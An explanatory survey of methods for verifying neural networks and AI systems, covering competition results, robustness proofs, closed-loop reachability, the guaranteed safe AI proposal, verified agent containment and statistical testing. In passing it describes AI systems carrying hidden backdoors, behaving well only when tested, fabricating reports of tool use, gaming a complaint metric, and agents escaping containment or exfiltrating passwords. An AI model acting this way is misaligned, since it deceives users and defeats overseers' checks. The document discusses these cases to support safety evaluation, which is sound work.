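VNN-COMP is an annual competition that tests how well verifiers work in practice. The 2026 edition compared 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. A *benchmark* is a set of related problems called *instances*, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Participants voted 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total, into the main track. Another six benchmarks, with 245 instances in total, formed an extended track.

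A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time. It lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, won with a score of 2,344 out of a possible 2,400. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also come first a year earlier, when only seven tools received a final placing (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second in 2026 with 3,108 instances solved. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

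Branch and bound accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, solved 46% of the instances by searching for counterexamples and then trying linear bounds without splitting.

The overall share of 94% is flattering, because almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark with very small networks. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
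|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | Recognise road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformer | Classify small images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |

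A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all its instances, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The designers also removed the images that a basic method could verify, so the 62% refers to the harder cases. On the traffic signs, the tools solved instances only by finding counterexamples, and proved none of the 45 specifications.

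### What "proved" means in the results

The organisers often don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool does, the reported proof counts as correct, so "proved" in the results means "reported as proved and not refuted".

This matters most for the vision transformers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may be right about the other 77, but the benchmark is a weak check on false proofs because its designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

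SobolBox, a clearer case, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it finds breaks the constraint. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited it with 204 proofs.

Penalties are just as hard to interpret, because they include missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received 94.

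Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU has known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard searches. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these but also received its only penalty on SoundnessBench. A stronger safeguard, which the organisers name as a longer-term goal, would be to require each tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Someone reviewing a safety claim would then no longer have to trust a large and rapidly changing verifier.

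### A proof about real numbers and a program that rounds

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Mathematicians reason about real numbers, but computers usually store numbers to a fixed precision and round after each operation. Consider a network that computes

*y* = (*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

In real arithmetic *y* equals *x*, so a verifier can prove that *y* is at least 0.5 whenever *x* is between 0.5 and 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers near 100,000,000 are spaced 8 apart, so the computer rounds the sum back to 100,000,000 and *y* is 0. The program therefore violates the specification on every input in that range, even though the proof is valid in real arithmetic.

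Errors this large are unusual, but small ones can change the result when a property barely holds or barely fails. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a violation of the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the stated input region, and they ran each one through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for executing networks. A counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if its output broke the constraint exactly, though one that fell short by at most 0.0001 still earned full points. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because a different program or processor could give a different result near the boundary. The hardware is therefore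 part of a proof's context, and an engineer who moves a verified network to a new chip has to consider whether the proof still applies.

VNN-LIB, the file format in which tools receive their specifications, has changed too. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation of the property. For the small network above, it would specify an *x* between −1 and 1 with *y* greater than 1.5, and the property holds if no such *x* exists. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists several flaws in the first version of the format. That version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants, and it had no way to state what kind of numbers the verifier should assume.

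The new version requires a number type for every input and output. An author who writes "float32" is asking about 32-bit arithmetic, while one who writes "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be unsound for the program. Roy and colleagues allowed "real" queries because many existing tools support only real numbers. A reviewer can now at least see from the type which kind of proof a developer has obtained.

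VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows one query to refer to several networks, or several copies of one network, so users can state many *k*-safety properties, which compare two or more runs. One example is monotonicity, the requirement that raising a certain input never lowers the output. On a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample to every one. Another benchmark compares networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after engineers retrain it or round its weights to save memory. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of 50 properties and refuted the other four.

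### Why most proofs cover only small regions

Nobody can define in pixels a region that contains every school bus with flashing lights, so researchers usually prove local robustness around photographs with known labels. In the vision transformer benchmark, the region around each photograph allows every colour value to change by up to 1/255 of its full range, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

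Such a region is a poor way to describe snow. A white flake in front of a dark window might raise a pixel from 40 to 240. If the engineer lets every pixel change by 200 steps, the region will include the snowy photograph, but also a uniformly grey picture with no bus in it. A network that labelled everything in that region "bus" would be useless. Snow makes large changes in particular patterns, whereas the region allows every pixel to change independently. Such a region is even less suited to describing a street in a new city, because a photograph of that street isn't an altered version of any photograph in the test set.

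Researchers often summarise local proofs as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the surrounding region. One network in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two steps. Training a network of the same design to withstand eight steps reduced accuracy on the unaltered images to 57.2%, and its certified accuracy was 35.5%.

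Certified accuracy combines proof with sampling. Each proof holds with certainty within its own region, but the 66% figure is an average over one set of photographs and could be much lower for photographs from another source. Randomised smoothing, which replaces the proof with sampled tests, has the same limitation.

A verifier could in principle check each new image as the camera records it. It could show that small changes to the image would not change the network's label, but not that the label is correct, because nobody has yet supplied the correct one. A network that labels a school bus as a lorry with high confidence could therefore pass the check.

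### Regions that mean something

Some researchers describe a network's input with quantities that people care about instead of pixels. They train a generator, a network that turns a few of these quantities into an image, and attach it to the network they want to check. The verifier treats the pair as one network that takes those quantities as input.

The cGAN benchmark does this for a camera that looks at a vehicle ahead. The generator receives the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the image. Another network uses the image to estimate the distance, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. Of 21 instances, α,β-CROWN proved eight and found counterexamples to twelve.

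Such a proof covers a range of distances and surroundings, which is much closer to an operational design domain than a range of pixel values is. But it applies only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce images of snow, the proof does not cover snow, even if the proof's description mentions "the surroundings". The generator is in effect part of the specification, so engineers have to validate it by comparing its images with real roads.

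Physical models avoid some of this uncertainty. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how an image changes when a robot's camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances, 93 of them with proofs. However, the camera movements in these instances are tiny, typically 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees, which is far less than a camera on a moving robot would move.

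Language needs a different approach because words don't vary continuously. In safeNLP, an existing language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers reword the sentence in several ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. A small classifier, which might detect that a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, must give the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. Some of those counterexamples may not match any possible sentence. The proofs don't cover rewordings that fall outside the boxes, or errors by the language model that produced the numbers.

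Verifiers can cover a whole input space when it has only a few dimensions. The cersyve benchmark has control tasks with two to six quantities, such as positions and speeds, and its specifications apply to every state within fixed limits. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all twelve instances, proving the specification in six and finding a counterexample in the other six. People often imagine this kind of guarantee when they hear that someone has verified a network, but for now it exists only for networks of about this size and for a few special designs.

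The assistant claim cannot currently be proved. Its inputs are conversations and tool logs, and its constraint concerns whether a sentence accurately reflects a log, which nobody has expressed as a condition on the network's output numbers. Even if someone did, the proof would have to cover a model millions of times larger than the transformers in the competition.

### Proofs from an understanding of the network

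In the small example at the start, anyone who notices that *y* is the absolute value of *x* can prove the bound in one line. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use this kind of insight in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

Researchers trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. A researcher who finds that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most can look for a shorter proof. This proof bounds how strongly the pattern holds for small groups of numbers and uses those bounds to derive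 a minimum accuracy for all lists.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the model, and a more faithful account of how the model works gave a better bound. This suggests that proofs can be used to test explanations of a network as well as to support safety claims. A correct explanation should help to prove something about the network, and a poor bound is a sign that the explanation has left something out.

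Compact proofs give a minimum accuracy over all inputs of a stated length, whereas local robustness proofs cover only inputs near a particular photograph or sentence. But the task had an exact right answer for every input, which is rarely true of language or images.

The main obstacle was the part of each model that followed no pattern the researchers could identify. Every step of a proof has to allow for the worst case in this part, and these allowances add up, as the two intervals in the small example added up to 2. In a larger model, with many more layers and a less complete explanation, the total allowance could easily make the bound useless.

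## Mathematical proofs about the system around the network

A car or aircraft does harm through its movements, usually after many decisions in a row, so a proof about a single network output doesn't show that the system is safe. Some researchers therefore try to prove properties of the whole system. One approach includes the learned controller in a mathematical model of the machine it steers. Another makes no assumptions about the learned part and proves that the ordinary software around it blocks certain actions.

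### A learned controller inside a model of physics

Adaptive cruise control is a simple example. Every tenth of a second, a small network receives the car's speed, the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and two settings, and chooses an acceleration. Equations of motion turn that acceleration into new speeds and positions, which the network receives at the next step. Engineers call this a closed loop. In the version in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the car ahead suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

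A simulation tries one starting point at a time. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of them together:

1. The tool starts with a range for each quantity. Here the car's speed is between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and the gap is between 79 and 100 metres.
2. It bounds the accelerations the network could choose anywhere in those ranges, often with bound propagation.
3. It calculates a set containing every state the two cars could reach during the next tenth of a second under any of those accelerations.
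4. It checks whether this set overlaps the unsafe region.
5. If there is no overlap, it repeats the process from the new set, for 50 steps in all.

The calculated set contains every state that the model can reach, and possibly some that it can't. If the set never overlaps the unsafe region, the specification holds for every starting point. If it does overlap, the tool can split the starting set into smaller pieces or look for a real trajectory that breaks the specification.

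The main difficulty is that the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a cart is *x* metres from its target, and its controller moves it half the remaining distance each time. If *x* is between 0.8 and 1, the next distance is between 0.4 and 0.5. A tool that uses plain intervals treats the distance and the move as independent, so it subtracts a move of 0.4 to 0.5 from a distance of 0.8 to 1 and gets a range of 0.3 to 0.6. The calculated range becomes 1.5 times wider at each step. After 20 steps it is about 665 metres wide, although the cart is within a thousandth of a millimetre of its target.

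The remedy, as with the small network earlier, is to record how the move depends on *x*, so that *x* − 0.5*x* simplifies to 0.5*x*. Current tools store such dependencies as polynomials or many-sided shapes. These are only approximate when the physics or the network is nonlinear, so some excess remains.

### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verifying systems of this kind. In 2026, four tools worked on twelve benchmarks. These are some of the results, with a dash where a tool reported none:

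| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | proved | proved | violation | proved |
| Airplane | violation | violation | – | violation |
| Robot navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 8 s |
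| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The two navigation controllers have the same design, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single points. All four tools could verify that one, so developers can train a controller in a way that makes it easier to verify.

The docking benchmark shows how the excess grows in practice. CORA's simulations looked stable while its calculated set grew out of control. JuliaReach produced a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Its proof for the quadrotor covers an initial set one hundredth as wide as the original in each of six quantities, or a trillionth of the original volume.

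In the single pendulum benchmark, a modelling choice reverses the verification result. The benchmark's controller acts at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. The immrax tool cannot represent this, so its analysis used a continuously reacting controller instead, with which the same network violates the specification.

With VerticalCAS, the collision adviser from the coverage example, the outcome also depends on how the pilot responds. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. The specification requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the next ten seconds. For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved this for a pilot who always follows the advice with medium acceleration, but found a violation for one who always picks the least helpful acceleration allowed. An airline that relied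 on the proof would need to know how its pilots respond.

The tools found violations for both kinds of pilot at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, but these are weak evidence against the networks. Under the benchmark's equations, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other comes within 100 feet after two seconds even if the pilot immediately pulls up as hard as the model allows, so no advice could have met the specification. The aircraft are also still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation would not be a near collision.

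Sasaki and colleagues note that the controllers are fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

The proofs also depend on the equations used to model the system. In the cruise control model, the car's acceleration approaches the value the network commands, with a lag of about half a second. The equations don't include tyre slip, so the proof doesn't cover an icy road, and repeating the analysis wouldn't reveal the problem.

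### Adding a camera

All these controllers receive exact speeds, angles and positions, but a car's network gets much of this information from cameras, so a closed-loop proof would need a model of how scenes become images. For each position of the car, the model would have to give every image the camera might record, in any light or weather and with any design of bus. The image generators described earlier do this for only a few quantities. The proof would also have to pass the set of possible images through the perception network at every step, and the excess would accumulate as it did for the cart.

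Engineers can avoid modelling images by assuming a limit on the perception error. For example, they might assume that the reported distance to a stopped bus is always within 2 metres of the true distance, and then prove that the car stops in time. Testers can measure the error separately on real roads. If heavy snow raises the error to 10 metres, the proof is still valid, but it no longer shows that the car will stop in time.

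The vehicle claim splits in the same way. Engineers could write a short program that holds the brakes on for as long as the perception network reports flashing lights, and prove that it always does so. They would need other evidence that the network reports the lights when they are flashing.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Seshia, whose advice on system-level specifications appeared earlier. Their proposal has three components:

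- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are uncertain about.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the cruise control example, these are the equations of motion, the minimum gap and the reachability tool.

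One argument for the proposal is that testing can miss dangerous behaviour. A developer could hide a backdoor, a trigger that produces harmful behaviour, so well that no practical test would find it. A system might also recognise tests and behave well only during them. Once a system is in use, people search for ways to make it fail. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. A proof that covers every input in the model would not depend on testers finding failures before attackers do.

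The proposal also does not require anyone to understand the AI system. A powerful but opaque system can suggest a plan, and a verifier can check it against the world model before it is carried out. This is attractive because the rules of a domain are often simpler than skilled behaviour in it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything a strong chess program has learned.

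### Disputes about the world model

For most uses of AI, nobody has an adequate world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about a real situation. Dickson concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

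Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but the model has to be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.9%, while one in a thousand gives only 37%. Someone also has to establish ε, presumably by comparing the model with observations, which may come from a different context.

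For human behaviour, they suggest listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. If the set includes a child running out from behind any parked car at any moment, the verifier will reject almost any speed on a residential street, but if the set leaves this out, the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

Another reply is that an AI system that can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This seems weaker, because causing harm requires predicting the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. The system's predictions could also exist only in weights that nobody can read.

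Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because reviewers can then argue about them. But some methods have to assume less than others. A road test in the rain, for example, includes the real effects of rain on tyres and cameras, even effects no engineer thought to write down.

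### Disputes about defining harm

The safety specification is also hard to write, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves explain at length. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on the user's health, finances and intentions, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the system never to give advice it *believes* is harmful would avoid some of these difficulties, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for that measure. For example, an assistant judged by user complaints might learn to give bad advice whose effects appear only years later.

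They reply that other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They also point out that many useful specifications don't mention harm. For example, the specification for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens needs only a list of sequences and a matching rule.

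By 2026, work related to the proposal had made clearer progress on software, where specifications are easier to write, than on models of society. Yao's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), evaluated how well language models write programs together with machine-checked proofs and developed a search method for the task. Max Tegmark, another author of the 2024 proposal, supervised the thesis. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) mentions Signal Shot, a project to verify a major application from end to end. Neither the thesis nor Signal Shot depends on a general definition of harm.

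### Proving what an agent cannot do

When an AI agent's model outputs a request, such as to read a file, an ordinary program called an agent framework carries it out. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved limits on what such a framework will do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports priorities chosen by more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. A related goal, provable mechanisms to stop specific dangerous actions by AI, ranked ninth among them in importance.

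Moon and Varshney used PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, and gave its agent four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps.

They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The AI model appears in it as a procedure with no contents. Dafny knows what type of action the procedure returns but nothing about how it chooses one, so the proof has to work for every action at every step. The argument is by induction:

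- At the start, the framework has done nothing that breaks the policy.
- Suppose it has kept to the policy so far, and any action at all arrives. If the policy allows the action, the framework carries it out, and otherwise it rejects it. Either way, it has still kept to the policy.

Moon and Varshney first prove this for a simple abstract model. They then show that every step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the abstract one. Dafny translates the verified code into Python.

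The claim therefore does not depend on context. A change of language, a jailbreak or a long conversation may change what the model requests, but the framework's limits stay the same. A verified framework would also block the tool calls that models in *Behavior Beyond Text* made after refusing in chat, if the policy forbade them.

However, the policy can mention only actions, their details and the framework's records. It can include "Pay at most £500 a day", because the framework can keep a running total, but not "Don't mislead the user", which depends on what the text means. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and deception, so this method cannot prove the assistant claim. Such a framework could still help by keeping a reliable log of tool calls for the test oracle.

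The guarantee also requires every effect on the outside world to pass through the verified interface. The proof does not cover an agent that finds another route, for example through a flaw in the operating system. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof guarantees very little. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination, as when an agent reads a password from an approved folder and sends it out with an approved email tool.

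Mistakes in the specification are harder to notice. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications and proofs for two example agents. They hid the program's code from the step that wrote the safety property, so that the property would not merely describe what the code already did. For comparison, they also ran a version with access to the code. When their template didn't fit the agent, that version left one of the template's records empty. The safety property covered every entry in the record, so it was automatically true when the record had no entries. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three quality checks designed to catch empty or undemanding specifications. The first formula for the vehicle claim had the same fault, since a car that never stops satisfies it.

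### Cheaper proofs of ordinary software

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software was the amount of work required. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

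The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Such tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

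Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. No one will read them, and no one needs to, because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that proof writing suits language models for this reason, since their mistakes waste time but don't produce false theorems. Reviewers still have to trust the checker, the specification, and the mathematical models of the processor and operating system. Anthropic's proofs concern RISC-V processors. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof about a complete program for the more widely used x86 processors.

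Now that proofs are easier to produce, it is more realistic to verify frameworks larger than PocketFlow, as well as braking programs and other software around a learned component. This helps less with the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and how to model it. For example, if a specification required only that a decompression library never crash, a library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it.

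The method also does not carry over to learned behaviour. A proof about a conventional program can follow the structure its programmer gave it. For example, if a loop checks the remaining space before it writes each byte, one short argument covers inputs of every length. Such an argument is rarely available for a trained network. Gross and Agrawal, who contributed to the Anthropic project, had also worked on the compact proofs for small transformers, where the main obstacle was the parts of the network that followed no known pattern.

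The program that runs a language model is ordinary software. Engineers could prove that it never crashes and multiplies every weight correctly, and the model could still generate a report of a web search that never took place.

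## Statistical bounds from sampled tests

Nobody can yet prove the assistant claim, but a developer can test it by collecting responses and counting those that misstate a tool. The sample can put an upper limit on the failure rate, though not reveal the exact rate, if the developer draws the responses independently (one draw has no influence on the next) from a named distribution, such as one month of consumer chat traffic. The limit holds for that traffic but may not hold for any other.

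### How many clean tests are enough

Let *p* be the share of responses in the distribution that misstate a tool. A random response is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random responses are all clean with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the assistant claim is false, *p* is above 0.0001 and this probability is below 0.9999ⁿ. The developer makes *n* large enough to bring that down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

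About 30,000 clean responses therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean tests put an upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate. For the vehicle claim, 300 clean encounters with a school bus would put the bound at about 1 in 100, which is far from showing that the vehicle never fails.

The 95% confidence level means that an assistant that breaks the limit passes the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that an assistant that passed meets the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on which assistants developers test. If they tested only assistants that break the limit, none of those that passed would meet it.

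The test is also hard on good assistants. One that fails once in 20,000 responses, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 clean ones. A developer can allow some failures in exchange for a larger sample:

| Failures allowed | Responses needed | Chance that an assistant at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
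| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

These figures assume that the grader catches every failure. With one that catches only half, the developer needs twice as many responses.

When some tests fail, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Let *X* be the number of failures in *n* independent tests, and suppose the tester observes *x*. The ends of the 95% interval are the rates that solve

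P(*X* ≤ *x* | *p*high) = 0.025 and P(*X* ≥ *x* | *p*low) = 0.025

The observed number of failures would be surprisingly low if the true rate were above *p*high, and surprisingly high if it were below *p*low. Four failures in 30,000 responses give an interval of about 3.6 to 34 per 100,000. The assistant claim's limit of 10 per 100,000 is inside that interval, so the test doesn't show whether the claim is true.

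This interval splits its 5% chance of error between the two ends. A developer who uses its upper end after a test with no failures therefore needs about 36,900 responses, rather than the 30,000 from the one-sided calculation above. Both methods count as "95% confidence", so developers should report which one they used.

### Near-copies and second attempts

A tester who is short of prompts might write 300 and use a language model to generate 100 versions of each. If the assistant treats all versions of a prompt alike, the 30,000 responses carry only as much information as 300, and finding no failures gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate.

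The copies usually behave similarly but not identically. As a rough guide, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of copies of each original and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 30,000 responses count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1 in 900. Responses from the same conversation can also be correlated, since one misstatement can lead to another. Drawing single responses at random from a large body of traffic mostly avoids this problem.

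Choosing tests after seeing the results can make almost any assistant look safe. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an assistant, all slightly above the limit, and releases one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer would have to test each version at 99.75% confidence, which takes about 60,000 clean responses.

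Dropping a prompt as "unrealistic" after the assistant fails on it causes a similar problem. Fixing the failures found in a sample and rerunning the same sample does too, because the rerun shows only that those failures are gone. A developer should choose the distribution, the sample size and the number of permitted failures before testing, and draw new responses after every fix.

### Guarantees for one image and for an average

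Randomised smoothing uses sampling to obtain a robustness guarantee for a single image. The system classifies thousands of copies of the image, each with different random noise, and outputs the most common label. Suppose a Clopper-Pearson lower limit shows that this label wins on at least a share *q* of noisy copies, where *q* is more than half. Then no change to the image smaller than

*r* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*q*)

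can alter the ideal majority label. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With *σ* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.99, *r* is 0.58. A change of that size could move one colour value by 58% of its range, or each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The guarantee applies to the voting system near that one image, not to the original network, and has a confidence level that reflects the random noise.

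Conformal risk control instead tunes a system so that its average error stays below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, tried it on a network that marks polyps in images of the gut. Raising a setting *λ* makes the network mark more pixels, and the loss is the share of true polyp pixels it misses. The developer measures the average loss *R*(*λ*) on *n* labelled images and picks the smallest *λ* for which

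(*nR*(*λ*) + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the target and *B* is the largest possible loss. Adding *B* allows for the next image being as bad as possible. With 1,000 labelled images and a target of 10%, the average loss on those images may be at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss on new images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The guarantee is an average over both the labelled images and the new one, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A hospital that calibrates once could be unlucky and exceed the 10% target. Missing every tenth polyp completely would also satisfy the target. The new image must be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference, so a new camera can break the guarantee.

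A developer could use the same method to set a filter that blocks doubtful answers from an assistant. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled responses. That is about a third of the 30,000 above, because a guarantee that holds only on average is weaker than one that holds with 95% confidence.

The method also requires that raising *λ* never increases the loss. A stricter filter can't let more misstatements through, but the loss may still rise if it also counts good answers that the filter blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this requirement, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the requirement with stability, which roughly means that no single example has much influence on the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds the excess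 loss by a term proportional to √(log *m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of settings considered. For 100 settings and 1,000 examples, the square root is about 0.07, which is large next to a target of 0.10.

### Writing down where the prompts come from

All of these methods need a distribution to sample from, and "prompts that people might send" is too vague. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for describing prompt distributions. The user draws a graph whose nodes are the parts of a situation, and writes a short program that picks nodes at random and turns them into a prompt. Lumos runs the program many times, passes the model's response to each prompt to an oracle, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval.

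In one example, the nodes are harmful questions and the edges connect related ones. The program follows a random path through three questions, and the conversation fails if any answer is unsafe. With a small change, the program can move to a milder question after a refusal and a more harmful one after an answer. Lumos can also express comparisons between runs, such as whether a model responds differently to a male and a female engineer after the same random introduction.

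Lumos requires outside tools to keep no state between runs, so that the samples stay independent. For example, a language model used as the oracle must start a new session for each run and must not change during the test.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on images from a driving simulator. They drew 200 samples for each combination of question and weather. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

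| Question | Model | Clear noon | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |
| | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |

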